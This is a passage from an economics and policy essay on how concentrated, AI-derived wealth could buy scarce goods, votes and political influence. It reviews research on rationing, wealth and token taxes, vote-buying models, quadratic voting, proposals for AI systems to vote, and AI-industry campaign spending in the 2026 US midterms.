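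A town could use the same power to recover wells from an AI-rich owner who rejects every offer, but it would have to find the money. It would then depend on its officials not to sell the wells again or run them for a favoured customer, because a rich buyer could try to buy influence over those officials instead of buying the wells.

### When equal rations do better than the market

Governments can also give everyone the same amount of a good and forbid resale. Dimand (2003), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, named after a 1970 essay by the economist James Tobin, describes how Tobin combined this approach with cash support. He favoured equal distribution outside the market for goods essential to life, along with a negative income tax, which pays people money when their income falls below a set level. He wanted the tax because it reduces poverty without interfering with prices. Tobin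 also stressed how readily supply responds to price. High prices lead producers to make more bread but can't increase the amount of land, so a ration does least damage where supply is fixed.

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity ...*, worked out when an equal ration of a scarce good beats selling it. The market lets people with greater needs buy more, but it also lets people with more money buy more. An equal ration ignores both differences. Weitzman assumes that each person buys

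*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

units of the good, where

- *p* is the price at which total demand equals the fixed supply;
- *ε* is the person's need compared with the average, which Weitzman measures by how much the person buys compared with others on the same income. It averages 0;
- *λ* is the person's *marginal utility of income*, the value to them of one more dollar. It is high for the poor and low for the rich, and averages 1;
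- *A* is what a person of average need would take if the good were free;
- *B* is how sharply purchases fall as the price rises.

He also assumes that need and income are unrelated. Let *m* be the supply per person. Since *ε* averages 0 and *λ* averages 1, the average purchase is *A* − *Bp*, which must equal *m*. A person's ideal share is *m* + *ε*, which is what they would buy if all incomes were equal. Weitzman scores each system by the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal, so a lower score is better.

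An equal ration gives everyone *m*. It misses the ideal by *ε*, and the average of *ε*² is the variance of needs, written V[*ε*]. The market gives each person *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*. Replacing *A* with *m* + *Bp* turns this into *m* + *ε* − *Bp*(*λ* − 1), which misses the ideal by *Bp*(*λ* − 1). The average square of that gap is *B*²*p*²V[*λ*], where V[*λ*] is the variance of the marginal utility of income. Subtracting the market's score from the ration's gives the market's advantage:

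V[*ε*] − *B*²*p*²V[*λ*]

The market does better when needs vary a lot and incomes are fairly equal, and rationing does better in the opposite case. If the good is home heating, with V[*ε*] = 4 and *Bp* = 2, the market's advantage is 4 − 4V[*λ*], so the market does better only when V[*λ*] is below 1. The two tie if, for example, a dollar is worth 0.5 to four-fifths of the population and 3 to the poorest fifth. The market then gives the poorest fifth 4 units less heating than the ideal and everyone else 1 unit more.

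Officials can't observe what a dollar is worth to someone, but Weitzman restates the test in terms of purchases. The market does better if the variance of purchases across the whole population is less than twice the variance among people with the same income. A government could estimate both variances from household bills.

The formula leaves out who receives the revenue. Weitzman warns that this might matter more than anything in the model, since the money could go to flood victims or to an oil billionaire. He also considers letting people resell their ration tickets. In standard theory everyone gains from this, because nobody has to sell, but it doesn't necessarily get more of the good to the people in greatest need. If the worry is a buyout, resale doesn't remove it, because an AI-rich buyer could buy up the tickets.

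### A buyer who never has enough

A few enormous fortunes barely raise V[*λ*], so they add little to the case for rationing. Suppose an extra dollar is worth nothing to the richest 1% of buyers, so their *λ* is 0. The other 99% must then have a *λ* of about 1.01 to keep the average at 1, and V[*λ*] is only about 0.01. With the same figures as before, the market does far better than the ration, scoring 0.04 against the ration's 4.

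This happens because people in the model want only a limited amount of a good, however rich they are. When *λ* is 0, the price has no effect and the person takes *A* + *ε* units, as if the good were free. If supply is 10 units per person, *A* is 12, so a billionaire with average needs uses 12 units of heating where the ideal is 10. In this model, a high V[*λ*] comes mainly from people who are very poor.

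Someone who wants control of a state will keep buying past 12 units. The buyer in the town of 1,000 voters needs 501 votes, and the last one is worth more than all those before it. Companies that buy inputs for production, such as an AI company buying electricity, also keep buying as long as each extra unit earns more than it costs. The formula also measures only how well the good matches people's needs, so it would leave out the harm even if it allowed for unlimited demand.

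Rationing can still help once such a company has taken its share. Suppose data centres buy so much energy that only 8 units per household remain instead of 10. *Bp* then has to rise from 2 to 4, and rationing becomes better once V[*λ*] exceeds 0.25. An equal ration would spread the remaining heating more fairly among households, but only a limit on the data centres or more supply would restore the lost 2 units.

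### Taxing the fortune instead

A wealth tax would leave every market open but reduce what AI-rich buyers could spend in all of them. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) sets out which taxes would work best as AI replaces human labour. It divides the change into two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use much of it themselves.

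For the first stage, they recommend relying mainly on a consumption tax. It works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth, and it does not discourage saving. A 100% tax on consumption is equivalent to a 50% tax on both. The tax is a good way to reach large fortunes in their model, where people want wealth only so that they or others can consume it later. But a farm or a newspaper is an asset, so its buyer pays no consumption tax on it. A 100% tax would halve the number of yachts a fortune could buy and leave the number of farms unchanged, so it offers little protection against a buyout.

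In the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. They treat this as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less capital to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. The next table applies a 4% tax to the earlier example, in which a buyer starts with 1% of all wealth and everyone else's wealth grows at 2% a year.

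| Growth of the buyer's wealth before tax | Years until the buyer holds half, without the tax | With a 4% tax, if people consume the revenue | With a 4% tax, if people save the revenue | Tax rate that would hold the buyer at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 61 | 132 | Never (levels off at 45%) | 7% |
| 20% a year | 28 | 38 | 41 | 15% |
| 30% a year | 19 | 23 | 24 | 22% |

The tax makes a large difference at 10% growth, especially if people invest the revenue in capital of their own, a form of the wider ownership that Growiec and colleagues favour. If growth is 30%, it delays the halfway point by only four or five years. Korinek and Lockwood chose the rate to give people the most consumption over time, which means letting AI capital keep growing. A tax meant to limit the owners' power would have to be several times higher and would reduce that growth.

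They also favour heavy taxes on *rents*, the returns an owner gets beyond what was needed to bring something into use. Unimproved land is the classic example, since taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land. Such a tax raises money from goods in fixed supply, but it can also make them easier to buy. If investors want a 5% return, land that earns $100 a year sells for $2,000. An 80% tax on that income lowers the price to $400. A buyer who wants control of the land then needs only a fifth of the cash up front, though they also owe $80 in tax each year.

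### What taxes miss and what limits miss

A wealth tax has to be collected from the owner, who may be in another country. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that AI companies can move ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. They propose taxing *tokens*, the small units of text that AI models process, wherever a customer uses them, so that a country with no AI industry could still collect revenue. But they would exempt purchases by businesses, and they haven't solved the problem of companies that run models on their own machines. An AI-rich buyer could earn its fortune in both of these ways.

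A country can limit purchases of land or votes even when the buyer's wealth is abroad, because the land and the voters are within its borders. For example, a small country that cannot tax a foreign AI company's fortune can still refuse to register the company as the owner of its farmland.

Taxes also do little to protect goods that are cheap relative to the buyer's wealth. A 90% wealth tax would leave someone with $1 billion with $100 million, enough to buy a majority in nearly 2,000 towns of 1,000 voters at $100 a vote. To stop such purchases, a tax would have to take almost everything the buyer owns.

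The state's need for revenue creates another weakness. By Korinek and Lockwood's formula, if a 1% rise in pay leads people to work 0.5% more, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of output when capital earns 40% of all income, and less than 10% when capital earns 90%. By then the government relies on AI owners for revenue, as Carvalho warned. Irwin and colleagues want the new taxes in place before this happens. Limits on buying political influence need to come at least as early. Korinek and Lockwood add that a direct levy on existing wealth can be attacked as expropriation, and that investors have trouble believing a promise to impose it only once.

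Limits on purchases fail in a different way, because they cover only the goods lawmakers have thought of. A buyer barred from owning farms can buy the mill, the bank that lends to farmers or the only road to the farms. It can also build power stations instead of buying them or, without acquiring anything, raise prices for customers who depend on its AI. A ban leaves the buyer's whole fortune available for other purchases. A tax high enough to slow the fortune's growth would give lawmakers more time to notice which goods they had missed.

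## Votes

In the town of 1,000 voters, the buyer paid 501 people $100 each, though even that may be more than necessary. One vote rarely changes a result, so a person who sells one gives up very little, however much the whole town stands to lose. A buyer who words the offer carefully can exploit this and sometimes pay nothing.

### How to win a vote without paying for it

Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer offers them a very low price for it and plans to cover it with houses, which would leave each neighbour worse off by, say, $10,000. They decide by majority vote, and left to themselves all three would vote no.

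Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour $10,001 if they vote yes together with exactly one other neighbour, and nothing otherwise. The developer therefore pays a neighbour only if their vote is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the result. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses.

| How the other two vote | This neighbour votes no | This neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
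| Both no | $0 | $0 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | +$1 |
| Both yes | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

Voting yes is never worse than voting no, and in one case it is a dollar better, so all three neighbours vote yes. No single vote is then pivotal, and the developer owes nothing. The neighbours lose $30,000 between them, and the developer would go ahead even if the houses brought in only $5,000. A single owner who bore the whole loss would have refused anything under $30,000.

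The method works with any number of voters and any majority short of unanimity. If the vote must be unanimous, every yes vote is pivotal and the developer must compensate every voter. Talking beforehand doesn't help the neighbours unless they can bind themselves to vote no. If the developer also offers a dollar for each yes vote that turns out not to be pivotal, each neighbour does better by voting yes whatever the others do, and the green space costs the developer $3 in bribes.

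Dal Bó's result depends on three assumptions: everyone knows how much each voter would lose, the buyer can make each payment depend on how everyone voted, and voters believe the buyer would pay any sum promised. He also assumes a single buyer, and voters who care only about money and the result. The buyer does not need to know the exact losses if it knows the largest loss anyone could suffer, because it can promise every voter slightly more than that.

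The assumption that voters believe the buyer's promises favours the rich. Voters may ignore a promise that the buyer could not afford, or one that exceeds what the buyer stands to gain. Dal Bó shows that with three voters, the buyer only has to be believed able to cover the losses of two of them, here a little over $20,000, and still pays almost nothing. Ordinary buyers try to look poor or uninterested to keep the price down, but a vote buyer saves on bribes by looking rich, because voters then believe promises that the buyer never has to keep. In a town of 1,000 voters who would each lose $10,000, the largest possible bill is about $5 million, if exactly 501 people vote yes. An AI-rich buyer could make such a promise credible, but few residents could.

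### Simpler offers and rival buyers

Contracts like the developer's are hard to explain to voters. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) shows that votes can be cheap even if the buyer simply offers money for a yes vote. In its three-member example, each member's loss is private and equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum, which I set at $10,000 to keep the figures comparable.

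 The buyer wants to be certain of two yes votes.

If the buyer bribes only two members, each must get $10,000, for a total of $20,000, because either might have the largest possible loss. If the buyer bribes all three, slightly more than $2,963 each is enough, for a total of about $8,889. The extra bribe more than halves the total because it makes each vote less likely to matter. Suppose members vote yes when their loss is below some fraction *v* of the maximum. One member's vote is pivotal if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has a probability of 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose loss is exactly *v* therefore compares the bribe with an expected cost of *v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*). That cost is highest when *v* is 2/3, where it equals 8/27 of the maximum loss, or $2,963. If the bribe exceeds this, every member votes yes, whatever their loss.

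In larger committees, the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 50% more members than the buyer needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. The cheapest number of members to bribe rises as members' losses vary more widely, and in some cases it is cheapest to bribe every member, however large the committee. The total cost of the bribes also grows more slowly than the committee, so adding voters protects a vote less than it seems to.

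Votes can stay cheap even when two parties compete to buy them. *Vote Buying*, a preliminary draft by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2004), models two parties that take turns raising their offers. If voters think their own votes hardly matter, they sell to the higher bidder, and the party with the larger budget wins at negligible cost. The poorer party doesn't bid because it knows it will be outbid and would still have to pay for any votes it was left holding. In one example, a party with a budget of 90 pays nothing to win a three-person election against a party with a budget of 30.

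The published version, *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008), measures the parties by how much they value winning instead of by their budgets. It compares buying votes outright with making campaign promises, which a party has to honour only if it wins. Voters tend to get far more from promises, because a losing party's promises cost it nothing. It can keep raising them, and the winner has to match them.

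### What secrecy adds and what penalties add

Most democracies protect elections with both a secret ballot and penalties for vote buying. Dal Bó's formulas can separate the effects of the two. When votes are secret, the developer cannot see whose vote was pivotal and can only promise payments that depend on the project passing. The developer must therefore pay two neighbours slightly more than $10,000 each, so that both gain if it passes. The third neighbour loses $10,000 and is paid nothing. A project worth $25,000 to the developer would therefore go ahead despite doing $30,000 of harm.

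Dal Bó models voters who lose something personally by voting yes, because they have a conscience or answer to constituents. An expected fine has a similar effect. A 5% chance of a $20,000 fine costs each vote seller $1,000 on average. If voting is open, the developer can cover this cost for all three neighbours without compensating them for the loss of the green space, because no single vote changes the outcome.

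| Lowest total bribe | No penalty | Expected penalty of $1,000 per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Open vote | Almost nothing | $3,000 |
| Secret vote | $20,000 | $22,000 |

In this example, secrecy protects votes better than the fine because it forces the buyer to pay for the harm the sellers suffer, while the fine adds only the expected penalty to the buyer's cost. With open voting, the expected penalty would have to be $20,000, twice each voter's loss, to protect votes as well as a secret ballot does. At a 5% chance of being caught, that means a fine of $400,000.

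The history of voting in Britain and the United States is broadly consistent with this. Dekel and colleagues cite the economists Anderson and Tollison, who argue that vote buying was widespread in both countries before the secret ballot, although it was never fully legal, and that buyers paid small sums. Without secrecy, legal disapproval had evidently not stopped the trade. Britain introduced secret voting with the Ballot Act of 1872 and tightened its law on corrupt practices in 1883. In a passage that Dal Bó quotes, Charles Dodgson, a voting theorist better known as Lewis Carroll, wrote in 1881 that bribery had been rampant in the days of open elections and hoped that the ballot had "largely diminished" it. Dodgson gave only his impression, but he wrote before the 1883 law and so cannot have been crediting it.

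Anderson and Tollison also argue that the end of vote buying contributed to the rise in social spending. This fits the comparison between purchases and promises, since parties that can no longer buy votes cheaply have to offer voters something else. But poorer people also gained the vote in this period, which could explain much of the rise.

Secrecy protects voters only while they cannot prove how they voted. A photograph of a marked ballot, or a postal ballot filled in while the buyer watches, returns the buyer to the situation in the top row of the table. Buyers can also pay opposing voters to stay at home, because anyone can see who goes to the polling station. Published vote totals reveal less about individual votes. Dal Bó finds that in groups of more than three, payments tied to the totals could in theory bring the buyer's cost back to almost nothing. But every voter would need to know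 all the offers and work through complicated reasoning, which he considers unrealistic in a general election.

In the town of 1,000, secrecy raises the cost of buying the vote to about $5 million, which would deter most local developers but not someone with billions. Fines on sellers have the same weakness, since the buyer can reimburse them. Against an AI-rich buyer, the law needs penalties that money cannot offset, such as prison or cancelling the result.

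Legislatures usually vote in public, though this reasoning seems to favour secrecy. Dal Bó defends public voting because constituents can see who voted for a bad project and remove them. If members fear removal enough, buying their votes costs as much under open voting as under secret voting, and honest members gradually replace corrupt ones. He would keep votes secret where constituents are inattentive or badly informed.

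A committee can also protect itself by letting its members decide, in a secret vote beforehand, to require unanimity in the open vote. If any neighbour could force this switch, the developer would have to compensate all three, at a cost of $30,000. But one neighbour could then block any proposal, good or bad. If the switch needed unanimous support, the developer could prevent it by paying a single neighbour $10,000.

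### When voters trade with each other

Defenders of vote markets usually have in mind trade among the voters themselves. Majority rule ignores how strongly people feel, so a majority that barely cares can defeat a minority that cares a great deal. In an example from Casella and colleagues, one option is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary, and the other is worth 30 to Eve. Maud and Mary win under majority rule, but all three would be better off if Eve paid each of them 13 to change the result.

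An ordinary market cannot reach that deal. Eve needs only one extra vote, so once she has bought Maud's for 11, Mary's is worthless and Mary would sell it for less. At any positive price, there are either too many votes for sale or too few. Casella and colleagues solve this by requiring supply and demand to match only on average. If nobody knows which option the others prefer, the price is 3, Maud offers her vote, Eve tries to buy one, and Mary is equally likely to do either. Whoever buys a vote holds two of the three and decides alone.

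The same thing happens in larger groups, at least in the equilibrium that Casella and colleagues describe. They prove that it is the only equilibrium with trade for three voters, but they don't prove this for larger groups. Only the two people who care most try to buy votes, and each wants a majority because anything less is useless. The result can be better than majority rule if one person cares far more than everyone else. In a group of 501, that person would have to care at least 20 times as much as the average voter outside the top two.

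*Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) examines elections in which people know which side has the majority. The voter who cares most about the outcome on each side again tries to buy control. In a large electorate, the minority then wins about half the time, whether it makes up 40% of voters or 5%.

Casella and colleagues tested their model on students at the California Institute of Technology, who earned points when their side won and had two minutes to trade before each vote. In groups of five, one of the two people with the most at stake gained a majority of the votes in 62.5% of rounds. This rose to 80% in the last set of rounds, when the students had more practice. In groups of nine, where a person had to buy four votes instead of two in the same two minutes to gain a majority, the figures were 10% and 20%.

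The 80% figure comes from just 20 rounds under four sets of stakes. A dictator emerged every time under three of them, but only once in five rounds under the fourth. The experiment therefore supports the prediction for small groups but provides little evidence about electorates. However, prices started too high and fell with practice, so the larger groups might have moved closer to dictatorship with more time.

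Every student had enough points to buy a majority, and the models likewise assume that nobody runs short of money. Whoever gained control therefore usually cared a lot about the result. Where wealth is very unequal, someone who cares little could gain control because they can easily afford the votes.

### Paying by the square

Some defenders of vote markets blame the flat price. Under *quadratic voting*, *v* votes cost *v*² dollars, so one vote costs $1 and two cost $4. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) explains the idea with two people, one of whom values a vote at $2 and the other at $4. At a flat price of $3, the first buys none and the second may buy many. Under quadratic voting, the marginal cost is 2*v* dollars per vote. Each person buys until this equals what a vote is worth to them, so the first buys one vote and the second buys two, in proportion to how much they care.

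Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that people buy votes in proportion to how much they care only if the cost is the square of the number of votes, provided all voters agree on how likely an extra vote is to change the result. If *v* votes cost *v*ᵃ, a person who cares by an amount *u* buys votes in proportion to *u* raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1). When *a* is 2, someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. When *a* is 1.1, each extra vote costs nearly the same as the last, and that person buys 1,024 times as many, which in practice means dictatorship. When *a* is 11, they buy only 7% more, which is close to one person, one vote.

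Quadratic voting would still favour the rich if votes were bought with dollars. If 1,000 residents each spent $100, they would have ten votes apiece, and a lone opponent would need 10,001 votes to beat them. Those votes would cost just over $100 million, which is about 2,000 times the price of the original buyout but within a billionaire's means. The opponent could also fund 100 helpers to buy 101 votes each, for a total of about $1 million. Quadratic voting therefore needs its own ban on vote buying.

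Lalley and Weyl's design gives everyone a stock of "voice credits" instead of dollars, for example in equal shares, to spend across many decisions. People can give up influence on one issue to gain more on another, which answers the complaint that majority rule ignores strength of feeling. The credits work like the rations in the previous section, and they keep wealth out of the result only if nobody can sell them or give them away. Lalley and Weyl report encouraging results from laboratory experiments and surveys. They call political uses far more speculative and advise against them before further trials on a smaller scale.

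### Where votes are already for sale

Company votes can be bought legally, since an ordinary share usually comes with a vote. An investor can even get votes with little exposure to the share price, by buying voting shares and selling borrowed non-voting shares in the same company, so that gains on one roughly cancel losses on the other. Dekel and colleagues cite evidence that the two kinds of share generally trade at similar prices, which implies that a vote costs very little, even though the buyer also gets every future vote.

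Borrowing shares shortly before a meeting is another way to separate votes from ownership. An investor who borrows $1 billion of shares for a week at a fee of 0.5% a year would pay less than $100,000 for the votes, then return the shares without bearing the consequences of the vote. Some online organisations have a similar weakness because they give votes to whoever holds their digital tokens, which people can buy and sometimes borrow.

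A takeover can put the same pressure on shareholders that the developer put on the neighbours. Louis-Sidois and Musolff give the example of a raider whose takeover would reduce the value of any shares the raider doesn't own. If shareholders expect the takeover to succeed whatever they do, each will sell at a low price, even though all of them would have preferred it to fail.

On the four questions, company votes resemble public votes in that they give power over others and their sale can harm shareholders who did not sell. They differ in supply and in how hard a sale is to undo. A company can issue more shares, and unhappy shareholders can usually sell theirs and leave, while citizens who lose control of their government may have nowhere to go. The case for a complete ban is therefore much weaker for company votes, although it is stronger when the company runs something people cannot do without.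 Some companies restrict the voting rights or sale of some shares to keep control in certain hands.

### If AI systems could vote

The supply of public votes depends on who counts as a voter. Goldstein and Salib warn that if each AI system had a vote, people could buy votes by buying computing power. Copying an AI system is comparatively cheap and its maker can adjust its preferences, whereas raising a child is expensive and parents have little control over the child's detailed political views. AI voters could soon outnumber people, and one owner could produce a large bloc that always voted the same way.

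Secret ballots and penalties for buying votes would do little to stop an owner from controlling how AI systems vote. A secret ballot deters bribery because the buyer can't check how the voter voted, but an owner who has shaped an AI system's preferences can predict its vote. A law against buying votes would not apply, because the owner pays the voter nothing and is buying computing power, which is an ordinary, legal purchase.

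Goldstein and Salib suggest several safeguards. The law could deny the vote to AI systems designed to obey a particular person, since their votes would only duplicate that person's. For systems with preferences of their own, the law could cap their combined share of the vote, limit how fast they reproduce, or require random variation in the political views of new copies.

A cap alone would leave a large advantage to anyone who controlled most of the AI voters. If AI systems held a fifth of all votes and one owner controlled them all, that owner would need just over three-eighths of the human votes for a majority. Denying the vote to systems that serve an owner would remove this advantage, but election officials would have to identify those systems, and owners would have a strong reason to make theirs look independent.

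## Campaign money and lobbying

A buyer who is not allowed to pay people for their votes can still lawfully spend money to persuade voters and to lobby the officials they elect. Most democracies allow both within limits, but the United States sets few. In 2026, AI companies and their investors tested how much influence their money could buy there.

### How money reaches lawmakers

The strictest American rules cover donations. One person may give a federal candidate up to $7,000 per election cycle, and companies may not donate to candidates at all. Parties can accept much more. Until June 2026, the law capped what a party could spend in consultation with a candidate, with limits ranging from about $65,000 in most House races to about $4.1 million in the largest Senate race. The Supreme Court then struck down those limits. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination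 limits* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan objected that parties could now act as a second chequebook for campaigns, with gifts of up to $500,000 from one donor.

*Independent spending* is money spent, without consulting any candidate, on messages that urge people to vote for or against a named candidate. It has no limit. Most of it goes through *super PACs*, committees that may collect unlimited sums from people and companies. A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for tighter rules, calls money given this way "dark money".

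*Lobbying* means paying people to argue a case to officials already in office. Federal lobbyists have to register and report what they are paid, but the law doesn't cap the amount. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, counted about $4.4 billion in federal lobbying spending in 2024. Paying an official for a particular decision is bribery, but it is legal to pay a lobbyist to draft a bill, bring experts to meetings and come back every week.

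Companies have a much stronger reason than citizens to spend money on campaigns and lobbying. Suppose a law would cost an AI company $10 billion and benefit 100 million people by $100 each. Lowering the law's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the company but costs each citizen only $1 on average, too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist.

### Why American courts protect spending

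In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court reasoned that reaching a mass audience costs money, so a limit on spending reduces how much people can say and how many can hear it. The Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers independent spending, but it let Congress limit donations because a candidate might promise a favour in return for one.

In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the Supreme Court's majority now accepts only one ground for limiting campaign money, which is to prevent *quid pro quo* corruption (the exchange of money for an official act) or its appearance. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the government may not restrict campaign money to reduce donors' "influence, ingratiation, gratitude, access, or the like". He thought disclosure, limits on donations and a ban on routing gifts to a candidate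 through a party were enough to prevent corrupt deals. Justice Kagan replied that disclosure would not uncover the deals the old limit was meant to prevent.

Under this doctrine, the Court does not accept the main argument for stopping a buyout, Walzer's objection to money that buys political power, as a lawful reason to limit spending. An AI-rich buyer who spends $1 billion on advertisements and asks for nothing in return has made no corrupt exchange, however much power the spending brings.

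Courts elsewhere accept that reason. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Canadian Supreme Court upheld caps on spending by outside groups because the wealthy could otherwise drown out everyone else. Britain also caps party spending. The limit in the 2024 general election was about £54,000 per seat contested, or roughly £35 million for all 650. These countries treat a campaign somewhat like a courtroom, where each side gets a comparable chance to speak. American judges worry more about governments deciding how much speech is enough, since the lawmakers who set a cap run for office under it.

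### The AI industry in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry copied its method of political spending from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour rules the industry opposes, and rewarding possible allies in both parties. Before the election, AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

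They were not all on one side. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) give the details behind the following table.

| Network | Funders and aims | Main bets | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; light regulation and one national law overriding state laws | $8.1 million against Alex Bores in a New York House primary; $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race | Bores lost; Graham lost, as did its candidates in two competitive House races |
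| Public First | Anthropic and its staff; stronger safeguards | About $15 million for Bores; candidates of both parties | Bores lost; four of its Democrats won House seats; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions; making AI money a political liability | Five general-election targets | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Democratic strategists; rules for AI and data centres | Six general-election targets | All six lost |

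Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, according to Gage. Sledge notes that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's groups did poorly while pro-safety groups "won big". He expected this to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. But the results are poor evidence that voters resisted the influence of money, because the pro-safety side spent more. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending, with $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the industry side. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

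The New York primary is the clearest contest between the two large networks. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, and his supporters at Public First outspent his opponents at Leading the Future by nearly two to one. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated a candidate it disliked, but the winner didn't share its views either. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

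Gage warns that the national swing also makes it hard to isolate the money's effect on the November results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people named other issues, such as the cost of living.

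Win rates are even less informative, because groups can choose races their candidates are sure to win. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing sides. Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million backed winners. Fewer people vote in primaries, and they can't use party labels to choose between candidates, so advertising is more likely to change the result.

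The advertisements were often not about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns. One AI-funded advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A donor who cares about one law can pay for whichever message will elect a friendly lawmaker, so voters may never hear about the policy the donor wants.

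### Whether a far larger budget would work

The AI groups' spending was small by American standards, totaling less than a sixth of the $500 million that campaigns and outside groups spent on Ohio's Senate race alone. Leading the Future also avoided hard contests. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

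Spending by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, provides a better test. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Musk spent more than $200 million to elect Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas. Paxton lost by 10 points. His opponent, James Talarico, ran an advertisement in which he stood before a wall of televisions showing Musk's attacks on him. Logan Phillips, an election forecaster whom Gioino interviewed, considers outside spending a poor predictor of results and donations from ordinary people a much better one.

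These facts suggest that extra advertisements bring diminishing returns and that very large spending can itself become an issue. They do not show that the money had no effect. Paxton might have lost by more without it, and ordinary people's donations may predict victory only because popular candidates attract donors. One race in a very good year for Democrats is also weak evidence about a close election, where a one-point shift could decide who controls Congress.

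Musk's political giving for the whole election cycle was about $450 million. At the pace 杨 reports for 2026, his fortune grew by that much roughly every ten hours. A buyer in his position could spend ten times as much in every election without noticing the cost, and could also pay for years of persuasion between elections, support candidates in thousands of local races or fund both sides in a primary.

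A larger budget matters most for threats. White thinks that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and a threat costs nothing if it works. Suppose a group promises to spend $20 million against any House member who votes for a bill. With $200 million, it can punish ten members. If 50 defy it together, it has only $4 million to spend against each, so members are safer acting as a group. With $4.4 billion, it can spend the full $20 million against each of the 218 members needed for a majority, and acting together no longer protects them. Like the developer's promise to the three neighbours, the threat works better the richer its maker is. The 2026 results weakened such threats by making targeted members look less likely to lose, but a few well-chosen victories for the groups could restore them.

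Money may also work better on ballot measures than in candidate races. Gioino notes that big money might still defeat a proposed wealth tax in California, which was on the ballot the same night and was trailing in the count. Any tax on AI fortunes could face the same kind of campaign.

### What limits have done

In September 2015, Brazil's Supreme Court banned company donations, which had supplied most of the money in the previous national election. A new law also capped spending in the 2016 mayoral races. If no candidate in a town had spent more than about 143,000 reais in 2012, the cap was a flat 100,000 reais, before an adjustment for inflation. In other towns, it was 70% of the highest amount spent in 2012. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, used this change in the formula to measure the caps' effect. Towns just above and below the threshold were otherwise alike,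 so a matching change in election results at that point is probably due to the caps.

Stricter caps brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made sitting mayors less likely to be reelected. This is evidence against the common objection that caps protect incumbents. Challengers do need money to catch up with better-known incumbents, but the incumbents in these towns seem to have had more money to lose. An earlier version of the study found no significant short-term improvement in education or health under the stricter caps.

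The ban on company donations shifted campaign funding to other sources. Individuals could still give up to 10% of their previous year's income, so someone who earned 50,000 reais could give 5,000, while someone who earned a billion could give 100 million. Rich candidates could also pay for their own campaigns. In 2017, Congress created a public campaign fund, which grew from 1.7 billion reais in 2018 to almost 5 billion in 2022. Parties share only 2% of it equally and divide the rest according to past votes and seats, so the fear that the rules protect those already in power is better founded here.

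The United States made the opposite change in 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling voided bans on independent spending by companies or unions in about half the states. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, compared state House elections before and after the ruling, using the states without bans as a control group. Republican candidates' chances of winning rose by about 4 percentage points where bans had ended, and by 10 or more in several states. La Raja and Schaffner (2014) studied four decades of state elections before the ruling and found that such bans had little effect on the balance between parties or the success of incumbents. Super PACs appeared only in 2010, so those older elections may understate the effect of unlimited spending now.

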